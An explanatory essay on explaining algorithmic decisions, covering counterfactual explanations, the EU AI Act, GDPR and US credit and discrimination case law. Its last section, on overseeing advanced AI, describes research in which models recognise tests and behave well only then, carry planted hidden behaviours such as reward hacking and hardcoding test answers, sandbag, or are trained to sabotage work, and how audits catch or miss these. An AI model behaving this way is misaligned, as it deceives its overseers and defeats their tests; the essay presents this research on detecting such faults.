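Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first part of the formula penalises altered applications that miss that score, and a higher λ increases the penalty. The second part, d, is the distance between the two applications. One way to measure it is to divide each change by how much that item typically varies between applicants, then add up the results.

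Suppose the model uses only income and debts, and approves people whose debts are at most 36% of their income. Clara's debts are 40% of her income. Incomes typically vary by £6,000 and debts by £2,000.

| Change that would get the loan | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from £27,000 to £30,000 | 3,000 ÷ 6,000 | 0.50 |
| Debts fall from £10,800 to £9,720 | 1,080 ÷ 2,000 | 0.54 |

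The income change is slightly closer, so the bank tells Clara that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £3,000 more. This is true, but Clara may have £1,080 in savings and no prospect of a pay rise. The explanation leaves out her easier option and the 36% limit, which would have let her work out both options herself.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan make a broader version of this criticism in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). Such explanations don't account for how much a change would burden the person, what she would prefer or how it would affect the rest of her life. To earn £3,000 more, Clara might have to take a night job and see less of her children. If the bank tried to recommend something more suitable, it would be judging for her how she ought to live. They therefore think that explanations meant to give people more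 control can give decision-makers more power. At a minimum, they say, decision-makers should disclose how they generate the explanations.

Vaassen wants affected people to have a wider choice of realistic strategies. He would also leave out patterns too fragile to plan around, such as a tiny advantage open only to a few applicants with unusual backgrounds.

Counterfactual explanations are less useful for contesting a decision than for planning. If the model also counted Clara's addresses, either a higher income or fewer moves might have got her the loan. A bank that expects complaints about the addresses can mention only the income. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations produced after a decision do not serve their purpose when the two sides have opposing interests, as Clara and the bank do.

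A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the reason for a decision was a good one, as with the bank that used postcodes. In Taylor's example, a lender refuses her a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. A longer history would have changed the result whether the lender treats it as a sign of responsible borrowing or only of being well off.

### Publishing goals, performance and safeguards

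Organisations could explain less about each decision and more about the system as a whole. Michele Loi and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2021, and Buijsman another in 2024. The organisation would publish what the system is for, how developers turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the system meets it. It would also report biases and how well human oversight and appeals work. Nobody would have to explain the model's inner workings.

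Suppose Clara's bank reports that it wants to avoid lending to people who will default, and that it trained the model to predict any missed payment in the first year. It also reports that officers re-examined 1,000 refusals and would have reversed 80. A consumer group could object that one missed payment is not a default, or that 8% of refusals is too many to get wrong. Lazar's political community would learn much of what it needs from this report, though he would also want to know which rules and evidence the system uses, who authorised it, and whether small changes in the data would reverse its decisions.

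Clara learns that about one refusal in twelve is wrong, but not whether hers is. Her refusal could be wrong even if the system is accurate enough to keep using. Buijsman concludes that this kind of transparency helps people challenge the system as a whole but gives them no way to challenge the reasoning behind a single decision.

### The case against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Depending on what the right would cover, they consider it superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what people need. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than in similar areas of social and scientific policy.

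Karlan and Kugelberg's argument has some force against explanations meant only to prevent discrimination or improve accuracy, because audits and trials often do these things better. But they accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision about an individual. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Clara's complaint about her addresses could be one of them, and it is hard to know how rare they are when people cannot see the reasoning they would need to contest. Even if they are too rare to support a general right, those cases still require understanding.

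Taylor raises three problems with a right to explanation. It may be impossible to find out which factors made a difference in a complex system. People often want reasons, and asking a machine for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. The right would also subject banks, schools and governments to far more scrutiny than human bank managers ever faced.

Clara can put her question to the bank, which partly answers the second problem. The bank chose the data, the target and the cut-off, and decided to keep using the model. Taylor allows that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but observes that owners often keep these hidden too. The bank could choose to disclose them. If it let the model find its own patterns, it may have no better reason than "people who moved often have defaulted more often in our records", but Clara can at least dispute that. If the bank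 cannot find out even this much, Taylor's first problem remains, and it is as much an objection to using the model as to the right.

Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, she argues, people can object without knowing why. She admits it is unclear how well this approach would protect individual autonomy. Figures on refusals might show that the bank turns away too many tenants, but Clara could not use them to decide whether to pay off her debts or stop moving.

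Vredenburgh's argument also fails if the burden on institutions is intolerable. She asks for a general description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it, rather than a personal account of every calculation. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which paper or signature was missing. A general description of a very complex model may be partly wrong. Vredenburgh would tolerate more inaccuracy when an institution hands out benefits such as jobs. When it imposes serious harms or decides on things people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave them no chance to learn how to comply.

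Openness has other drawbacks. Vaassen warns that it may most benefit people who can already afford what the system rewards, such as an expensive university. People may also game the criteria. If GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs, students would join just to get a job, and membership would be a weaker sign of their skills. These are reasons to limit what organisations disclose, but they are weaker reasons not to tell Clara that the bank counted her addresses.

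Another objection is that human decision-makers often give unreliable reasons, so we have no reason to expect more from a model. A loan officer may sincerely blame Clara's debts when he actually turned her down because he disliked her accent.

Lazar replies that an institution can explain a decision without revealing anyone's private motives. It can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave, whether it treated similar cases alike and who had the authority to decide. Buijsman adds that other people can judge a stated reason even if the person who gave it does not fully understand his own motives. If the officer writes that debts of 40% are too high, Clara can check the figure, dispute the limit and look for people with higher debts whom the bank approved. She might still miss his hidden dislike of her accent, so stated reasons protect her only imperfectly.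 People therefore should not trust such reasons blindly, whether they come from a person or a machine, but the objection does not show that Clara would be better off without them.

### An account of the model or of the decision?

A completely true account of the model could be useless to Clara. Vaassen gives the example of telling a rejected applicant that his application activated node 64879508, which in turn activated one node and inhibited another. Clara needs to know what the bank held against her and why, so the bank owes her an account of the decision rather than of the model.

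That account must describe how the bank actually reached the decision, not just sound plausible. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI use hearing transcripts and documents to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits. A human referee would review each draft, then sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

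Every claimant would get written reasons, possibly excellent ones. If the referee weighs the evidence and comes to accept those reasons, they are the reasons for the decision, but five minutes is very little time to read a hearing transcript and make up her mind. If she signs after a quick look, the ruling contains an argument for the result, but nobody knows whether that argument had anything to do with how the AI system reached it. The claimant could then refute every sentence without addressing what counted against him.

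How much the bank has to understand about its model therefore depends on the model's role in the decision. If the bank refuses everyone below a cut-off score, the decision rests on how the model treated Clara's income, debts and addresses. Someone at the bank has to understand that treatment and be able to defend it, but doesn't have to understand the model's internals. If an officer makes up his own mind and can explain the refusal without mentioning the model, as Buijsman recommends, his reasons are enough.

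A bank that can do neither might still have an accurate model with equal error rates for every group. But even if it published its accuracy and error rates, Clara could not use them to argue that she should not have been refused the loan for moving house.

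## What does the law require people to understand?

Besides any moral duty to Clara, her bank would have legal duties to explain its refusal if it were in Ohio, or if it were in Vienna and let its model make the decision. Lawmakers and judges have decided, case by case, what overseers, companies and refused applicants must be able to understand. Few of these rules concern a model's internals, and people can follow some of them without understanding the system at all.

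### What European overseers must be able to do

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or rate people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, a provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them do five things. The official text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

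| Point in Article 14(4) | What overseers must be able to do | What they have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's relevant "capacities and limitations", monitor it and deal with anomalies | its abilities, limits and normal behaviour |
| (b) | stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems | a human habit, not the system |
| (c) | interpret the output correctly | what the output means, and perhaps what produced it |
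| (d) | decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | nothing about the model |
| (e) | intervene, or stop the system safely | how to work the controls |

Only points (a) and (c) require people to understand the system's behaviour. A loan officer who knows that the bank's model is unreliable for self-employed applicants has some of the understanding that point (a) requires, even if she doesn't know why the model fails. Points (d) and (e) give her powers, and she needs some evidence to use them well, but that evidence can come from an applicant's file or a sudden jump in refusals.

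Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", but it does not require those people to succeed. Experiments on human reviewers give reason to doubt that they can always do what the article describes.

Two other articles support this one. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must write instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. If the system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that capability too. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

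For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act relies on human confirmation as a substitute for understanding. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. They can compare the photographs without knowing how the software matched them. But EU or national law can waive this check for the police and border authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

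### Is this a duty to make AI explainable?

Suppose about three in 100 applicants with a credit score of 70 default. A loan officer who knows this can interpret the score as a level of risk, even if she doesn't know what raised or lowered it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act requires that she also be able to interpret the score in terms of those factors.

In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues argued that the Act, then still a draft, neither required explanation techniques nor banned opaque models. They thought the Act was meant to achieve its aims through documentation, other forms of transparency and human oversight. Others had argued that companies would have to replace opaque models with transparent ones.

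The Act's final wording supports Panigutti and colleagues. The Commission's 2021 draft called for overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while the Act calls for them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The Act also mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers should take into account. A provider could therefore argue that good instructions and error rates are enough. But a provider that gives an officer a bare score, without indicating what it means or when it is unreliable, would struggle to show that she can interpret it correctly.

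In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz and colleagues examined several areas of European law and found that each calls for explanations with different properties. They concluded that current explanation methods do not fully meet these needs, partly because the explanations may not match what the model did.

In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) ask whether the Act's oversight rules make AI fairer. They identify three ways overseers might do this: correcting bias, being accountable to others, and bringing empathy to decisions. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. One reason is that explanations and transparency can themselves lead people to rely too much on AI. They also criticise how the Act divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on how long oversight should last.

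Panigutti and colleagues wrote before the final Act gave affected people a right to explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

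This explanation covers the decision, not the model's internals. If an officer refused Clara for his own reasons, the bank could give those reasons. If the bank refused her only because her score was low, it would probably have to find out what lowered the score.

The right covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. It also doesn't apply where another EU law already gives the same right. The EU's data protection law already covers many decisions that a system makes alone, so the right is most useful when a person makes the decision with an AI system's help.

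### When the European duties begin

None of these duties for high-risk systems has practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of them. Providers and deployers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply for the systems in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI systems in regulated products. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

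Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the new regulation did not postpone, so it falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But a refused applicant cannot use it yet. In the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), which answers questions about the proposed delay, the Commission explained that no system legally counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying high-risk systems apply. Until then, nobody has to provide the explanation. The final regulation postponed those classification rules too, so applicants should be able to use Article 86 from 2 December 2027.

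Even then, many systems may be exempt. If a bank starts using a credit model before that date, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will cover the model only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The new regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they now have to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge, so a company runs less risk if an individual employee knows too little.

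### Sensitive data for finding bias

An auditor cannot compare approval rates between ethnic groups without knowing each applicant's ethnicity. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations from processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The ban does not cover sex or age, so a bank can compare men and women more easily than ethnic groups. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) treats the restriction as a conflict between data protection law and anti-discrimination law.

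The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys a credit model can now use this exception to test the model on its own applicants.

*Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets strict conditions. The bank must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not work. It must protect the sensitive data, control who sees them, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also may not give other parties access to the data, which seems to prevent it from using this exception to share the records with an outside auditor.

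The Commission proposed allowing such processing where "necessary", but lawmakers kept the older standard of "strictly necessary". The article permits the processing by deployers and by providers of ordinary systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

### The ten-euro phone contract

Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The most important European ruling on explanations came from a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, whom the court called CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as too great a risk.

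When CK asked, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged them, a second court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

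The second court referred the question to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which answered it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the agency used. If the agency's real assessment differed from the good score it sent her, the agency must explain the difference.

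The agency cannot meet this duty by sending CK a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The judges reasoned that people need to understand why a decision went against them to contest it, and that neither document would help CK understand. They added that a company must explain even a complicated system.

An explanation therefore has to be both true and understandable. A sentence about "limited financial history" would be easy to follow, but it would fail if that did not lower her score. Companies with opaque models may find it hard to meet both conditions, especially if they rely on post-hoc explanations.

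The judges suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The agency could work this out by changing her entries and rerunning the model, without studying its internals. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, and a company could likewise choose which factors to mention. The ruling does not require national courts to accept such an explanation as sufficient.

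Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

A company cannot always avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to someone else. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as well, but White & Case reported in July 2026 that lawmakers were still negotiating them.

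### Why American lenders must give reasons

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for much longer, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added this duty in 1976. A Senate committee expected the explanations to discourage discrimination, show applicants where their credit was weak, and let them correct a lender that had acted on wrong information.

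These purposes explain why the reasons must be specific. If a lender tells Clara only that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score", she cannot tell whether it confused her with someone else or counted a loan she has repaid. Federal rules expressly reject that answer, along with vague references to the lender's internal policies. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A lender whose model uses thousands of card transactions therefore has to identify the few factors that most affected its decision.

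The lender can name "length of residence" without saying why it mattered, so Clara could do little more than check that the fact was correct and perhaps wait a few years before applying again. CK's right to know the procedure and principles would give her more grounds to challenge the factor itself if she thought it was unreasonable.

### Forbidden grounds and unequal results

American law defines discrimination in two main ways, which require different kinds of evidence. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that seems neutral but harms one group more than another without sufficient justification.

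Disparate treatment depends on the grounds for a decision. The city of Los Angeles once made female employees pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average. The statistics were right, but in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled the practice illegal because it treated each woman according to her sex. Likewise, a lender that uses a model to charge women more cannot defend the practice by showing that the model's predictions are accurate.

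To prove disparate treatment by a model, someone has to show that a protected characteristic affected the decision. A list of the model's inputs or a paired test may be enough to show this without studying the model's internals. Differences in approval rates alone are usually not enough, because they could have other causes.

A disparate impact claim starts from those rates. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had intended to discriminate.

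A typical employment case now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with a smaller disparity.

People could sometimes go through all three steps without understanding the model. The worker can show a disparity by counting results. She normally has to identify the practice that caused it, but a 1991 act of Congress lets her challenge the whole decision process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The employer can compare the model's scores with how well people later did their jobs. To find an alternative, an expert can train other models and compare their accuracy and selection rates.

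At the Danish company Danfoss, women earned 6.85% less than men on average, and employees could not tell how the company had calculated individual supplements to their pay. In 1989 the European Court of Justice ruled that in such a case the employer has to prove that its pay system does not discriminate, without the women first having to understand how it works.

Both American standards have changed recently. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (June 2025), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that members of majority groups do not need extra evidence to bring a disparate treatment case. Some language models favour Black or female applicants in hiring tests, and a white or male applicant rejected by such a model can now sue on the same terms as anyone else.

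The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases as little priority as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints about employers, decided to close its pending ones by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove the standard from its lending rules, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise it.

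However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. States also have their own laws, and Massachusetts reached its settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025, after the president's order. The change mostly affects who will gather the data to show a disparity. Federal agencies can demand records that a single applicant would struggle to get, and without them she may be unable to show even a large disparity.

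### Results that nobody could check

People can also lack the information they need because an organisation keeps it secret. Secrecy can leave someone in the same position as opacity, but the two need different remedies, as three court cases show.

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a statistical system from the software company SAS. The system compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with average progress, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If the pupils' progress was 3 points below average and the standard error was 1.2, the teacher's score was −2.5, well below average. The district could use low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers.

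The teachers could not check the scores because SAS kept its equations and source code secret. The district did not verify the results either. Even if a teacher found a mistake, correcting it would have required rerunning the whole analysis, which could have changed other teachers' scores. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that this violated their constitutional right to a fair procedure. He dismissed their separate claim that the system was too irrational to use.

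Secrecy was the main problem in Houston. With the data and code, an expert could have recalculated a teacher's score and found any mistakes, even if the teacher could not follow the statistics. The judge wrote that if a secret algorithm prevents a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret, in this case SAS's code, intact. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that could not be verified.

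The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It combined records from different agencies, including those on work, taxes, housing and debts, and flagged people for investigation. The authorities did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. They also kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

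In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the system was not transparent and verifiable enough. They could not check whether it discriminated, which was a particular concern because the authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods.

Here too, the court found that the system was secret, not that it was too complex to understand. The government said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, while the campaigners who had sued suspected more advanced machine learning. The judges could not tell who was right because the government had not shown them the model. If it was a simple decision tree, an independent expert could have read it and checked for discrimination. The people SyRI flagged also needed to know that they had been flagged, which they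 could not have learned from understanding how the model worked.

The Court of Justice addressed opacity itself in a 2022 case about airline passengers, *Ligue des droits humains*. EU law allows authorities to compare passengers' booking data with "pre-determined" criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The judges held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human intervention. They observed that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had singled out a passenger, which could deprive that passenger of an effective way to challenge the result in court. Showing a judge the program, as Dun & Bradstreet may have to do, would not help if the judge and experts could not work out the reason either.

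## Does overseeing advanced AI require looking inside it?

A court can order a company to hand over its program, but even the company may not know how the program will behave. This is a serious problem for developers of advanced language models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models now work as agents, writing and running software for hours with little supervision. Before releasing one, a developer has to judge whether it might deceive its users or sabotage their work.

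A bank can learn how its credit model treats women by testing it, because an ordinary credit model behaves the same way in a test as in use. An advanced language model can sometimes recognise a test and might then behave well only because it is being tested, so its good behaviour may not continue once people start using it.

### Tests that every model passes

Call a model sound if it would behave as well in use as it does in tests, and unsound if it behaves well in tests only because it recognises them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is unsound. It runs a test that any sound model would pass. An unsound model would recognise the test and pass too, so the chance that the model is unsound after a pass is:

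(0.05 × 1) ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05

The developer has learned nothing, and a thousand more passes would leave the figure at 5%. Durán and Jongsma's case for relying on a good record assumes that a bad system would have a worse one, but here a bad system's record would be just as good.

Now suppose the developer also has a detector that reads the model's internals. It goes off for 80% of unsound models and 2% of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, 50 of them unsound, the results would be:

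| | Unsound models | Sound models | Chance that such a model is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector goes off | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Detector stays silent | 10 | 931 | 1% |

Even this imperfect detector tells the developer more than any number of passed tests.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar argument without the numbers in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answers may be worth something, but they are obviously unreliable. At the time, he knew of no solid evidence of deception outside somewhat artificial experiments. By December 2026, Lindsey had reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

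The argument depends on unsound models passing every test. Suppose instead that an unsound model fails 1% of tests, and that the failures are independent. It has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, and those passes would lower the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is unsound from 5% to 1.9%. After 300 passes, the estimate would be about 0.3%. Developers run thousands of tests, so they can learn a lot about a model that fails only rarely, and looking inside is most valuable when an unsound model would pass every test.

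### How to check the detector

To measure how many unsound models the detector catches, the developer needs models already known to be unsound. But the detector is meant for models whose faults nobody can see in their behaviour. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model on purpose and check whether the detector finds it.

A planted fault may look different inside the model from one that arises naturally. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with planted faults, cites evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. Suppose the detector catches 80% of planted faults but only 30% of natural ones. If it found nothing, a developer relying on the 80% figure would think the chance of unsoundness had fallen to 1%, when it had fallen only to 3.6%.

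False alarms are just as hard to measure, because nobody can be certain which models are sound. A detector might go off when a model is processing a story about a dishonest robot. If the detector went off for 10% of sound models rather than 2%, the chance that a flagged model is unsound would be 30% instead of 68%.

A strict standard would require far more evidence. If the developer wants a model the detector doesn't flag to have no more than a 0.1% chance of being unsound, the detector would have to catch about 98% of unsound models. To be 95% confident that it does, the developer would have to test it on about 160 unsound models without a miss. AuditBench has 56 models, which share 14 different faults.

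The detector also gives the developer far less than an understanding of the model. It could be a linear probe, which outputs a number but doesn't show why the model is unsound or what it would do. The argument from test-aware models therefore supports giving the developer access to the model's internals, but not necessarily requiring the developer to understand them.

Understanding could still be important for validation. If the developer knew what the probe responds to and how the model uses that signal, it would have some reason to expect the probe to work on faults unlike the planted ones. Otherwise, the developer can only test the probe on as many kinds of fault as possible and hope that the real fault resembles one of them.

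### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can also compare ways of auditing a model by planting a fault in it, because they then know the right answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its answers earned rewards. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded. Amodei writes that some teams made productive use of interpretability tools. That is evidence that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them. The researchers could not repeat the exercise with the same people, because they already knew the answer.

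Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator, so they could repeat the search as often as they liked. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining these conditions gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

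The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Successful investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 35.5% |
| Helper that has the model continue plain text | no | 58.0% |
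| Helper that has the model write the user's messages | no | 53.2% |
| Helper that chooses how the model's replies begin | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by an automated tester | no | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. A model that has learned not to reveal information when answering as an assistant may reveal it when writing in another format. The agent needed this second model. When it had to use the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, and it often didn't use them at all.

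Tools that read or changed a model's internals helped only with the easiest models, those in which the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker secrecy training. On these models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When the researchers used example conversations instead of documents but kept the weaker secrecy training, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A developer that had tried these tools only on the easiest models would have overestimated their usefulness.

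The internals sometimes provided a valuable clue. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Using ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight attempts. But it succeeded in 15 with the helper that has the model continue plain text.

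None of the internal tools helped with models that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent usually found this behaviour by having the models write the user's messages, because the models invented users who said they worked for Anthropic.

The agent also had trouble interpreting what it saw. One kind of model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder showed relevant features inthe model, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent did not understand what they meant. It asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It made similar mistakes with evidence from behaviour, such as interpreting a model's growing enthusiasm as flattery. A more capable investigator might have learned more from both kinds of evidence.

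AuditBench is good evidence that auditors can often find planted behaviours without looking inside a model. It is weaker evidence about models that can tell when they are being tested, because all 56 of its models show their behaviour once an auditor finds the right situation. Models that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities are a closer comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues note that querying such models was not enough to identify them in a 2025 exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, though this does not show that access to their internals would have been enough.

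### Catching saboteurs from their behaviour

Anthropic already relies heavily on behavioural audits before it releases a model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that the company developed for its assessment of Claude 4. The agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, and it found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

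Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the company's full procedure. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work and trained three copies to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. They also included two models that weren't trained to do this. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations and other test runs. A researcher who hadn't been told which models were the saboteurs then had two hours to identify them.

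He sorted all five models correctly without anyone needing to look at their internals. He put the chance that each of the three saboteurs was trying to harm the company above 97%, and gave the other two less than 50%.

The automated tester flagged only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had detected clear sabotage by the other two in individual runs, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of runs. Suppose 10 of 2,100 runs score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2. The ten bad runs raise the average by only 0.04, but anyone who reads them sees the problem at once. The researcher found most of his evidence by reading runs with high scores.

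The test was easier than the case that worries Amodei, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage or to recognise tests. They conclude that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that sabotaged the company openly, but say subtler sabotage still needs testing.

### Looking inside before release

Developers can also examine a model's internals to find out whether its good behaviour depends on recognising tests. They identify a pattern of internal activity that tracks whether the model treats a situation as a test, weaken that pattern and rerun the tests. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Simple ways of steering the model's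 activity worked better than more complex tools.

This method could make tests informative again. Suppose an unsound model fails half the tests once the developer has weakened the pattern, while a sound model still passes them all. Five passes in a row would lower the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is unsound from 5% to about 0.2%. But changing a model's internals can make a sound model look bad. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have.

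When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into sentences. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* (2026), the translations showed that the model had recognised it was being tested without writing this down.

Such sentences are much easier to read than thousands of numbers, but they may be wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical blog post, warns that the translator can make up the thoughts it reports, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given sentence. A developer can check a translation by changing the activity and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. An unchecked translation has the same weaknesses as other post-hoc explanations.

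Developers also look inside models after something has gone wrong. Lindsey says that investigations of recent incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the situation led to its decision. The model's internals are one source of evidence. Investigators can also change details of the situation and run the model again, as the agent that found the cause of Gemma's coding mistake did. This is harder when the model spent hours working with other people's systems, because investigators have to recreate all those systems.

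### What outside auditors could do with the weights

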